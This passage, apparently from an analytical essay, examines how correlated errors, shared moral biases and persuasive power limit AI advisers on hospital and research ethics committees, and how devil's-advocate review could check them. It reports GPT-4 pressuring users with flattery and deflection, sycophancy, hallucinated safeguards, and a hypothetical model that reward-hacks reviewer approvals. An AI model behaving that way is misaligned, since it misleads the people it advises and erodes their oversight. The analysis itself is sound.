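| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

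The last three rows show each factor's estimated effect with the others held constant. On Helm, which includes many well-known commercial models, having different developers had little effect, while accuracy had a large one. A hospital that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get advisers that share many errors.

Company names are not a reliable guide to which models make different mistakes, either. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

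The same study includes a task closer to moral judgment than exam questions, which have right answers. Twenty models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own for 450 résumé-job pairs. The models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Coming from the same company did not raise the correlation by a statistically significant amount. Some of the correlation comes from subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings, as it did with the outcomes in Spiro's forecasting study.

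Shared errors also make an AI worse at checking another AI. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those weaker than the grader scored too high, because the grader marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

### What counts as too similar

Comparing the 60 percent figure with 33 percent assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting. If one of a question's three wrong answers attracts 75 percent of those who get it wrong, and the other two attract 12.5 percent each, two models with nothing in common would give the same answer 59 percent of the time when both are wrong.

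Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much such differences matter by reanalysing data from the same two rankings, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer option. (Garg also worked on the earlier paper.) The unexplained correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This baseline has its own weakness because the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the calculation treats the affected questions as hard and finds no excess similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed related, but they began to look alike as the researchers added other companies' models. The researchers can't tell whether the models on Helm are nearly independent or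 so similar that the method misses the similarity. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

If a committee's second adviser misses what the first one missed, it has failed as a check, whatever the cause. The cause matters when the committee looks for a remedy. An adviser trained on different text may catch errors that came from the first one's training text, but if the question is hard, switching to another developer probably won't help.

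### Agreement on moral questions

Moral questions have no answer key, so the natural baseline for their difficulty is how often people agree with each other. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that human annotators gave the same moral verdict 88.1 percent of the time, and frontier models did so 91.2 percent of the time. The models therefore disagreed with each other about a quarter less often than people did, even though they included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which come from three different companies. They also matched the human majority in 88 to 89 percent of cases, but often on different moral grounds, so agreement on one case doesn't guarantee agreement on the next.

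The annotators' high agreement suggests that most of these cases were fairly easy. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports tests of older models, such as OpenAI's o1, on dilemmas that divided people more. Where nearly everyone agreed, the models' verdicts were close to theirs. Where people split about evenly, the share of models' verdicts on each side differed from the human share by about 30 percentage points, even when the researchers used a council of models. The best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

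This undermines the idea that disagreement between models shows which questions need more thought. If people split 50–50 on a case and the models' verdicts split 80–20, two random people will disagree half the time, but two random model verdicts will differ only 32 percent of the time. A committee that looks closer only when its advisers disagree may overlook some of the questions that divide people most.

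*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also found that the models cited autonomy more than any other value. It made up 22.3 percent of the values in their explanations, compared with 5.5 percent in people's. If the hospital's adviser gives too much weight to patients' autonomy when families ask doctors to hide a diagnosis, advisers from rival companies may well make the same mistake and appear to confirm its advice.

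Reading the advisers' reasons may not help much. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' explanations by stage of moral development and found that each model reasoned in nearly the same way about six very different dilemmas, whereas people's reasoning varies more with the situation. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a much lower stage. Five explanations that all appeal to dignity and rights can look like independent reasoning when they are closer to a shared writing habit.

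All these measurements are rough. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and they concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

### Shared biases and stable differences

Some moral biases appear in several companies' models. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with two OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In the first of its four studies (described in Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*), 285 Americans and the four models responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models showed a stronger bias than people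 towards doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. They were also more altruistic in the group problems.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media gives the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. People did not have this bias. If five advisers shared it, all five could answer "no" when the committee asked whether doctors should tell a dying patient the truth, and "no" again when it asked whether doctors should keep the truth from her. The committee would mistake either set of answers for a consensus.

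The second study found both biases again with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and the third found them in everyday conflicts taken from Reddit. The fourth compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause. The version Meta had trained to be a chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and answering "no". Neither bias appeared in the version without that training or in one trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. If other companies have similar ideas of a good chatbot, their models could acquire these biases even from different training text. But the fourth study tested only one family of models.

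*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

Newer models no longer all lean the same way. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about 1.35 million times, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. Every configuration showed some such bias, but the type differed. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no", whether asked "do you approve?" or "do you oppose?", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, though some of its data were missing. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no bias on yes-or-no questions, but when the options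 were A and B, it favoured whichever one affirmed the question, scoring 0.42 on a similar scale.

Two advisers with the same view of a case can therefore disagree because of how the committee phrased its question. The committee can guard against this by asking each adviser both versions of the question or by letting it answer in its own words. In Huang's study, the models' free-text decisions closely matched their numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

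Apart from their biases, the models mostly ranked the dilemmas in a similar order, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash consistently ranked them differently. Other studies also find lasting differences between models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different companies' models systematically give different weights to basic moral concerns such as loyalty. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas about people with characteristics protected by anti-discrimination law. Openly released models favoured marginalised groups more strongly than closed models did.

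These differences give the committee a limited variety of advisers to choose from. Most of the models in the study of moral foundations placed more weight than average Americans on the concerns that liberals emphasise, and less on those that conservatives emphasise. If four advisers all lean the same way by different amounts, comparing them will show which leans most, but not that they share a bias.

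### What five advisers are worth

If the committee consults five advisers whose views correlate at 0.6, they are equivalent to about 1.5 independent advisers. The formula for the effective number of judges gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5.

| Advisers consulted | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

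The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, but it is plausible. On questions with known answers, the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.57. On moral questions, advisers, like human judges, may agree partly because they are right, so the formula may undervalue them.

When the correlation between advisers' errors is 0.6, the second adviser adds the equivalent of 0.25 of an independent judge, and the next three together add 0.22. Two or three advisers are therefore enough for most purposes, and the committee would gain more by finding one that differs from the rest than by adding more similar ones. A person who is as accurate as the models, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would add a full judge, more than any number of extra models could add at that correlation.

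Only someone who has not consulted AI can provide a judgment free of its influence. Someone who forms her view by comparing five chatbots has had more AI advice than someone who uses one. Her judgment might still be independent of the adviser under review, but not of anything all five share. If they all overvalue autonomy, she may come to overvalue it too, and she would not discover this by comparing their answers.

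Agreement among the five advisers can also make the committee too confident. Suppose each adviser is twice as likely to endorse a sound decision as an unsound one. If the five were independent, they would be 32 times as likely to unanimously endorse a sound decision as an unsound one, so their agreement should raise the committee's confidence from 50 to 97 percent. If together they provide only as much evidence as about 1.5 independent advisers, it should raise confidence to roughly 73 percent. Members who see the same answer from five different companies' advisers will probably feel closer to 97 percent confident.

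### When two advisers agree or conflict

The closest experiment on how people use several moral advisers is the third study in Wolff's dissertation. He gave 361 German-speaking participants two life-and-death dilemmas and two everyday ones, each with two pieces of advice. ChatGPT wrote both pieces, but one was presented as coming from an AI and the other from a person, whose photograph appeared beside it. The two advisers recommended the same option in some cases and opposite options in others.

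When the advisers agreed, 61 to 68 percent of participants followed them, depending on the dilemma. The advised option was chosen at random, so about half of participants would have matched the advice even if it had no effect. Participants' answers on a 100-point scale differed by about 25 points depending on which option both advisers backed. Wolff argues that two agreeing advisers persuade people more than one does. That is plausible, but this study had no single-adviser group, and his evidence is a comparison with his earlier studies, which used different dilemmas.

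When the advisers conflicted, participants showed no overall preference for the AI or the person. Between 44 and 52 percent sided with each adviser, and a few stayed exactly in the middle. In one of the life-and-death dilemmas, 66 percent chose the option with the better overall consequences when the advisers conflicted, almost the same as the 67 percent who chose it across all cases where the advisers agreed. Opposing recommendations may largely cancel out and leave people with the view they would have held anyway, but this can't be confirmed without a group that received no advice.

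If that is right, mixed advisers protect people's own judgment only when the advisers disagree, which may not happen often. If any two of three models agree on 91.2 percent of yes-or-no verdicts, all three will agree on about 87 percent. In those cases, the unanimous advisers probably influence committee members more than a single adviser would.

Participants who had to choose between the advisers tended to side with the one they found more helpful. Each extra point in the AI's helpfulness rating roughly doubled the odds of following it. Wolff warns that people may instead have called an adviser helpful because it backed what they already wanted to do. The human adviser's sex, though irrelevant, also seemed to matter. In the life-and-death dilemmas, the odds of following the AI were about half as high when the human adviser was the same sex as the participant.

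The study compared an AI with a person, and no one seems to have repeated it with advisers from two AI companies. A committee choosing between chatbots has no photographs to influence it, but it could still be influenced if one chatbot writes more warmly than another.

### Costs, and how long the differences last

Subscriptions are cheap compared with a panel. At an assumed $25 per person a month, five advisers for a committee of nine would cost $13,500 a year, instead of $2,700 for one. Reading the answers is a larger burden. If each of four extra answers takes three minutes to read, nine members judging 100 cases a year will spend 180 extra hours on them. One clerk could put the questions to all five advisers and pass on only the disagreements, but the clerk would then decide what counts as a disagreement, and therefore what the committee sees. The hospital must also either send patient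 details to five companies instead of one or remove anything that could identify the patients.

Adding advisers that differ from one another provides a useful check, but it also makes it easier for a member to find one that supports her preferred view. If each of five independent advisers has a 20 percent chance of supporting it, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will. If the advisers were identical, the chance would stay at 20 percent. A hospital can limit this selective use of advice by fixing the list of advisers and the wording of the question in advance, and by keeping every answer on file next to the members' own sealed entries.

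As developers compete to build better models, their models may become more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, even when their companies and architectures differ. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* reports that each major company's larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. Most models depart from that baseline in a similar direction, so they may also be moving closer to each other, though the study does not establish this.

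*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on self-driving-car dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. The models' judgments changed with updates but did not consistently move closer to people's. No one seems to have tracked whether the moral views of different companies' models are converging over several generations.

A hospital therefore can't measure the correlation between its advisers once and rely on the result for years. It could keep a private set of a few hundred past cases and put them to every adviser after each update. If two advisers had begun to give nearly identical answers, it could replace one of them. It could also keep a copy of an openly released model on its own computers, where no developer can update it. That model would be a useful reference point because its moral leanings would stay fixed. But its medical knowledge would also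 stay fixed, so after a few years its advice would ignore treatments that had changed what patients could expect.

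## People assigned to argue against the AI's advice

Advisers from several companies may all endorse the same bad recommendation, leaving nobody to argue against it. In adversarial review, an institution assigns a person to do so. From 1587, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Catholic Church had a "devil's advocate" argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983, but it later invited Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her. It decided that his argument was irrelevant.

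Research on groups suggests that it matters a great deal whether someone objects because it is his job, as the devil's advocate did, or because he believes what he says, as Hitchens did.

### How a review could work

Suppose the hospital's AI adviser recommends telling a dying patient the truth against her family's wishes. The chair picks one committee member by lot to oppose the advice. The opponent reads the patient's file, and a clerk tells her what the adviser recommends but not why, because knowing the reasons could influence which points she argues. She writes the best case she can for the opposite course, then reads the adviser's reasons and adds a reply addressing any faults she finds in them.

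The other members read both cases and decide. The minutes record the best objection, the members' answer to it, and whether anyone sincerely agreed with the opponent.

The minutes should record assigned and sincere objections separately because they differ as evidence. In the invented figures for a committee with no history with the adviser, members reject 70 percent of unsound recommendations and 10 percent of sound ones. A rejection is therefore seven times as likely when the recommendation is unsound, and it should lower a person's confidence that the advice is sound from 50 to about 13 percent. An assigned opponent objects to everything, so only the content of her objection, not the fact that she objects, should change anyone's confidence. She can provide a little more information if the rules let her report privately that she found nothing serious.

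### Assigned and sincere dissent

In 1998, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began to test whether a devil's advocate has the same effect as someone who sincerely disagrees. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. All of them favoured a low sum, under $150,000. The researchers had written the messages in advance, but each participant believed they came from the others. Some participants saw everyone agree with them, some saw one person argue for a high sum, and some saw the same arguments from a person the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

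Participants who faced the sincere dissenter later listed more thoughts of their own, on both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held. Deciding how much to compensate someone for suffering is close to a moral question, so an ethics committee has reason to worry that hearing an assigned opponent could make its members more confident in the AI's advice.

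*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates are less effective than sincere dissenters because people doubt that they believe their own arguments. Participants worked on a management problem with either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. They knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, knew that she believed the opposite, or didn't know what she believed. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than the devil's advocate did in any of these three versions. Asking someone to argue for what she already believed removed the benefit, even though she used the same words. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently because nobody can persuade her to change her position.

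These experiments measured how many thoughts and solutions people produced, not whether their decisions were correct, and they mainly compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. A devil's advocate looks more useful when the alternative is no dissent. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a research summary by Schwenk (1990) in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the research mixed. Some of the benefit may come from the orderly discussion the procedure imposes.

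The clearest evidence on decisions comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), in which 135 groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. In most groups, each member knew only some of the facts, and the best candidate looked mediocre until the members pooled what they knew.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
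|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but all favoured wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, though with so few groups the difference between 7 and 26 percent was barely statistically significant. Groups that disagreed talked longer and brought up 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 54 percent in groups that agreed. But members of the disagreeing groups really did hold different views and different facts. An assigned opponent who reads the same file as everyone else has no new facts to bring, so she should also be able to question the nurses and the family.

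*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. The two may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups became less inclined to persist with a losing course when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

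A committee could therefore start by looking for someone who disagrees with the advice. If members write down their views before seeing the adviser's answer, the chair can ask anyone whose view conflicts with the advice to argue against it, and appoint an opponent only if there is no such person. On a committee whose views have drifted towards the adviser's, the chair will have to appoint one most of the time.

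### Arguing with the AI directly

Someone assigned to argue against an AI's advice might try to test its reasoning by arguing with the AI. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a Harvard Business School working paper, describes 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried something similar while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

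Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how GPT-4's replies to consultants escalated in three steps. When the consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. When they pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more questions, the replies combined claims of credibility, more logical argument and attempts at rapport. An apology could come with a claim that the error was minor or that the user had failed to supply the data.

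*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be those who tried to check the answers. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may have had no correct answer, in which case defending an answer wasn't wrong. A count of tactics also doesn't measure how often the consultants gave in.

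The second of these objections is part of a more general problem. If the model defends good and bad recommendations alike, the opponent learns nothing from its replies. Some models are instead sycophantic, giving way to whatever the user seems to want, and she learns nothing from their concessions either. In both cases, she has to settle the point outside the chat, by reading the cited study or asking someone who knows the family.

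She also risks changing her own mind for bad reasons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far AIs and people shifted others' views in written conversations. In three of their four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with a person, depending on the type of persuader.

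The AIs had instructions to persuade, which a hospital's adviser would not normally have, and the participants had no duty to resist. An opponent whose job is to find fault may resist better. But the consultants found that an adviser defends its own recommendation without being told to. It is safer for the opponent to send the adviser a short list of questions and work out her reply to its answers with another person.

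### Arguing before human judges

An opponent who addresses her colleagues rather than the AI still has to compete with the AI to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues chose strong human competitors. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who picked the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. The prizes were as high as £1,000.

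| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a chat about something neutral |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

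In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, more than three times the 7 pence for professional canvassers, although their firm had raised money for that charity for years.

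The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, and about 12 when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. With those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters.

A committee could easily copy this restriction by allowing the adviser and the opponent 500 words each and showing both texts together. The opponent would probably do better than the debaters did, since she could prepare her text over several days, while they had to compose every message during the conversation. Limits also make fact-checking more practical. If each claim takes five minutes to verify, 37 claims take about three hours and 12 take one. Somebody has to verify them, because participants could hardly tell accurate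 claims from inaccurate ones, and both were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a debate in which listeners hear both sides, so the size of the AI's advantage in front of a committee is unknown. It may be smaller on moral questions, where facts settle less. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would do little to protect a committee that votes the same afternoon, or one that consults its adviser every week and may be persuaded again before the last effect has worn off.

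### Research ethics committees

Research ethics committees decide whether studies on people may go ahead. A language model could help them sort study protocols by how much scrutiny each needs, and a common safeguard would be to have a person check the sorting. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, an article in *Ethics & Human Research*, argues that this person can make matters worse.

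A model can't observe whether a study respects its participants, so it relies on proxies, which are observable features that stand in for an ethical principle. Suppose a doctor wants to recruit her own patients for a trial. The consent form is easy to read and says that taking part is voluntary, so the model rates the protocol low-risk. But the patients depend on her for treatment and may be afraid to refuse. The human reviewer's job is to notice cases like this, where a protocol satisfies the proxy but may violate the principle.

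The article names four ways involving the reviewer can backfire. She may rely too much on the model and skip reading the protocol. When she asks why it gave a low rating, it may hallucinate a safeguard the study doesn't have. It may be sycophantic and confirm whatever her question implies. The fourth is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure without achieving what the measure is for. For instance, if the developer retrains the model on reviewers' approvals, and tired reviewers approve any summary that mentions vulnerable patients in a reassuring tone, the model will learn to write reassuring summaries. Its ratings will look better each year because more reviewers approve them, even though trials that pressure patients still pass.

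Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that human oversight in general can turn into a rubber stamp unless the person has the time, information and incentives to contest the system's output.

The article lists adversarial debate as a remedy, along with structured prompts, calibration drills and making the model work from retrieved documents. A reviewer assigned to argue against the low rating would have to write the best case for full review, rather than judge whether the rating seems reasonable. She could hardly do that without opening the protocol. In the example, asking why a patient might feel unable to refuse would lead her straight to the doctor's double role.

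Suppose the opponent examines 100 protocols that the model rated low-risk, of which 5 actually need full review. She makes a convincing case against 3 of the 5, but also against 19 of the other 95, so only 3 of her 22 objections are right. This would be a serious problem at a patient's bedside, where a wrong decision either way can do harm. In triage, the committee can send all 22 protocols to full review without working out which objections are right. It still avoids 78 full reviews, though this delays 19 acceptable studies.

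The committee should also keep some of the opponent's objections out of the data used to retrain the model. Otherwise the model may learn to write summaries that she can't fault, and nobody could tell whether its sorting had improved or only its wording.

### Time, routine and careers

Dissent takes time. In the pilot-selection experiment, groups that disagreed talked for 25.8 minutes on average, compared with 15.2 for groups that agreed. If an assigned opponent lengthened a nine-member committee's discussions by the same amount, 100 cases a year would take about 160 more hours of members' time. Three hours of preparation per case would add another 300 hours. Assigning an opponent only in a random fifth of cases, plus any that a member asks for, would reduce the total from 460 hours to a little over 90.

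The opposition can also become a formality. *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract in Business Standard from a book on group decisions, points out that a devil's advocate, unlike a real dissenter, has little to gain from challenging the majority hard. It recommends giving roles to people with different knowledge instead. A consultant quoted in Corporate Board Member's *Should Boards Use The ‘Devil’s Advocate’ Strategy?* advises against always using the same person. Rotation would keep colleagues from ignoring one familiar critic, but each new opponent would have less practice. The hospital could test whether its opponents are still trying by occasionally giving them a recommendation with a deliberate flaw, such as a study that doesn't support the claim, and counting how many find it. The chair would have to reveal the flaw before anyone acted on the advice.

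People who dissent sincerely may suffer for it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) examines groups with unequal power, where people keep quiet for fear of exclusion. A nurse who repeatedly opposes an adviser that the hospital's director bought may worry about her next promotion. Assigning the role of dissenter by lot protects her, because nobody can tell whether she means what she says. But Nemeth's experiments suggest that listeners think less openly when they know someone is only playing a part.

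*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a different way to protect dissenters, in which a language model presents the minority's opinions to the group as the model's own. That is a poor choice when the group is checking an AI, because another AI would word the objections. A trusted clerk could read out anonymous objections instead. Members would know that someone on the committee believed the objections, though on a committee of nine they might guess who.

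### Opponents whose views the AI has shaped

The opponent can expose a bad argument even if she has come to share the adviser's outlook after two years with it. Defence lawyers do something similar when they find flaws in the case against a client they believe to be guilty. The opponent can check whether a cited study exists, whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, and whether the adviser recommended the opposite in a similar case last year. The pilot-selection experiment gives this some support, because groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every member favoured a wrong candidate.

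The reply applies to faults that a careful reader can find in the argument, but not to considerations that the adviser has left out and the opponent no longer thinks of. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a devil's advocate had the same effect on the group whatever she believed, but they had scripted her arguments, whereas a real opponent has to think of her own. If the adviser has taught her to put patients' autonomy first, she may describe the family's wish to protect their mother as mere sentiment, and her colleagues will reject a weak version of a serious view. Asking a chatbot for objections may not help, since it may leave out the same considerations.

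The opponent can get some of the missing arguments from people who hold them. The family can explain their reasons, and a chaplain may know the tradition behind them. Committee minutes from before the adviser arrived may also contain a better defence of such families than any current member would write. Before the meeting, she could show her text to someone who sincerely believes its conclusion and ask whether they would have argued it the same way.

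Even a well-argued objection has to convince the judges, who may have used the same adviser for as long as the objector has. They will probably accept an objection that a study the adviser cited doesn't exist. But if the objection is that the adviser gives autonomy too much weight, they will assess it by the weight they now give autonomy themselves, which the adviser may have influenced. For such questions, the committee would do better to send the advice and the objection to people who have not used the adviser.
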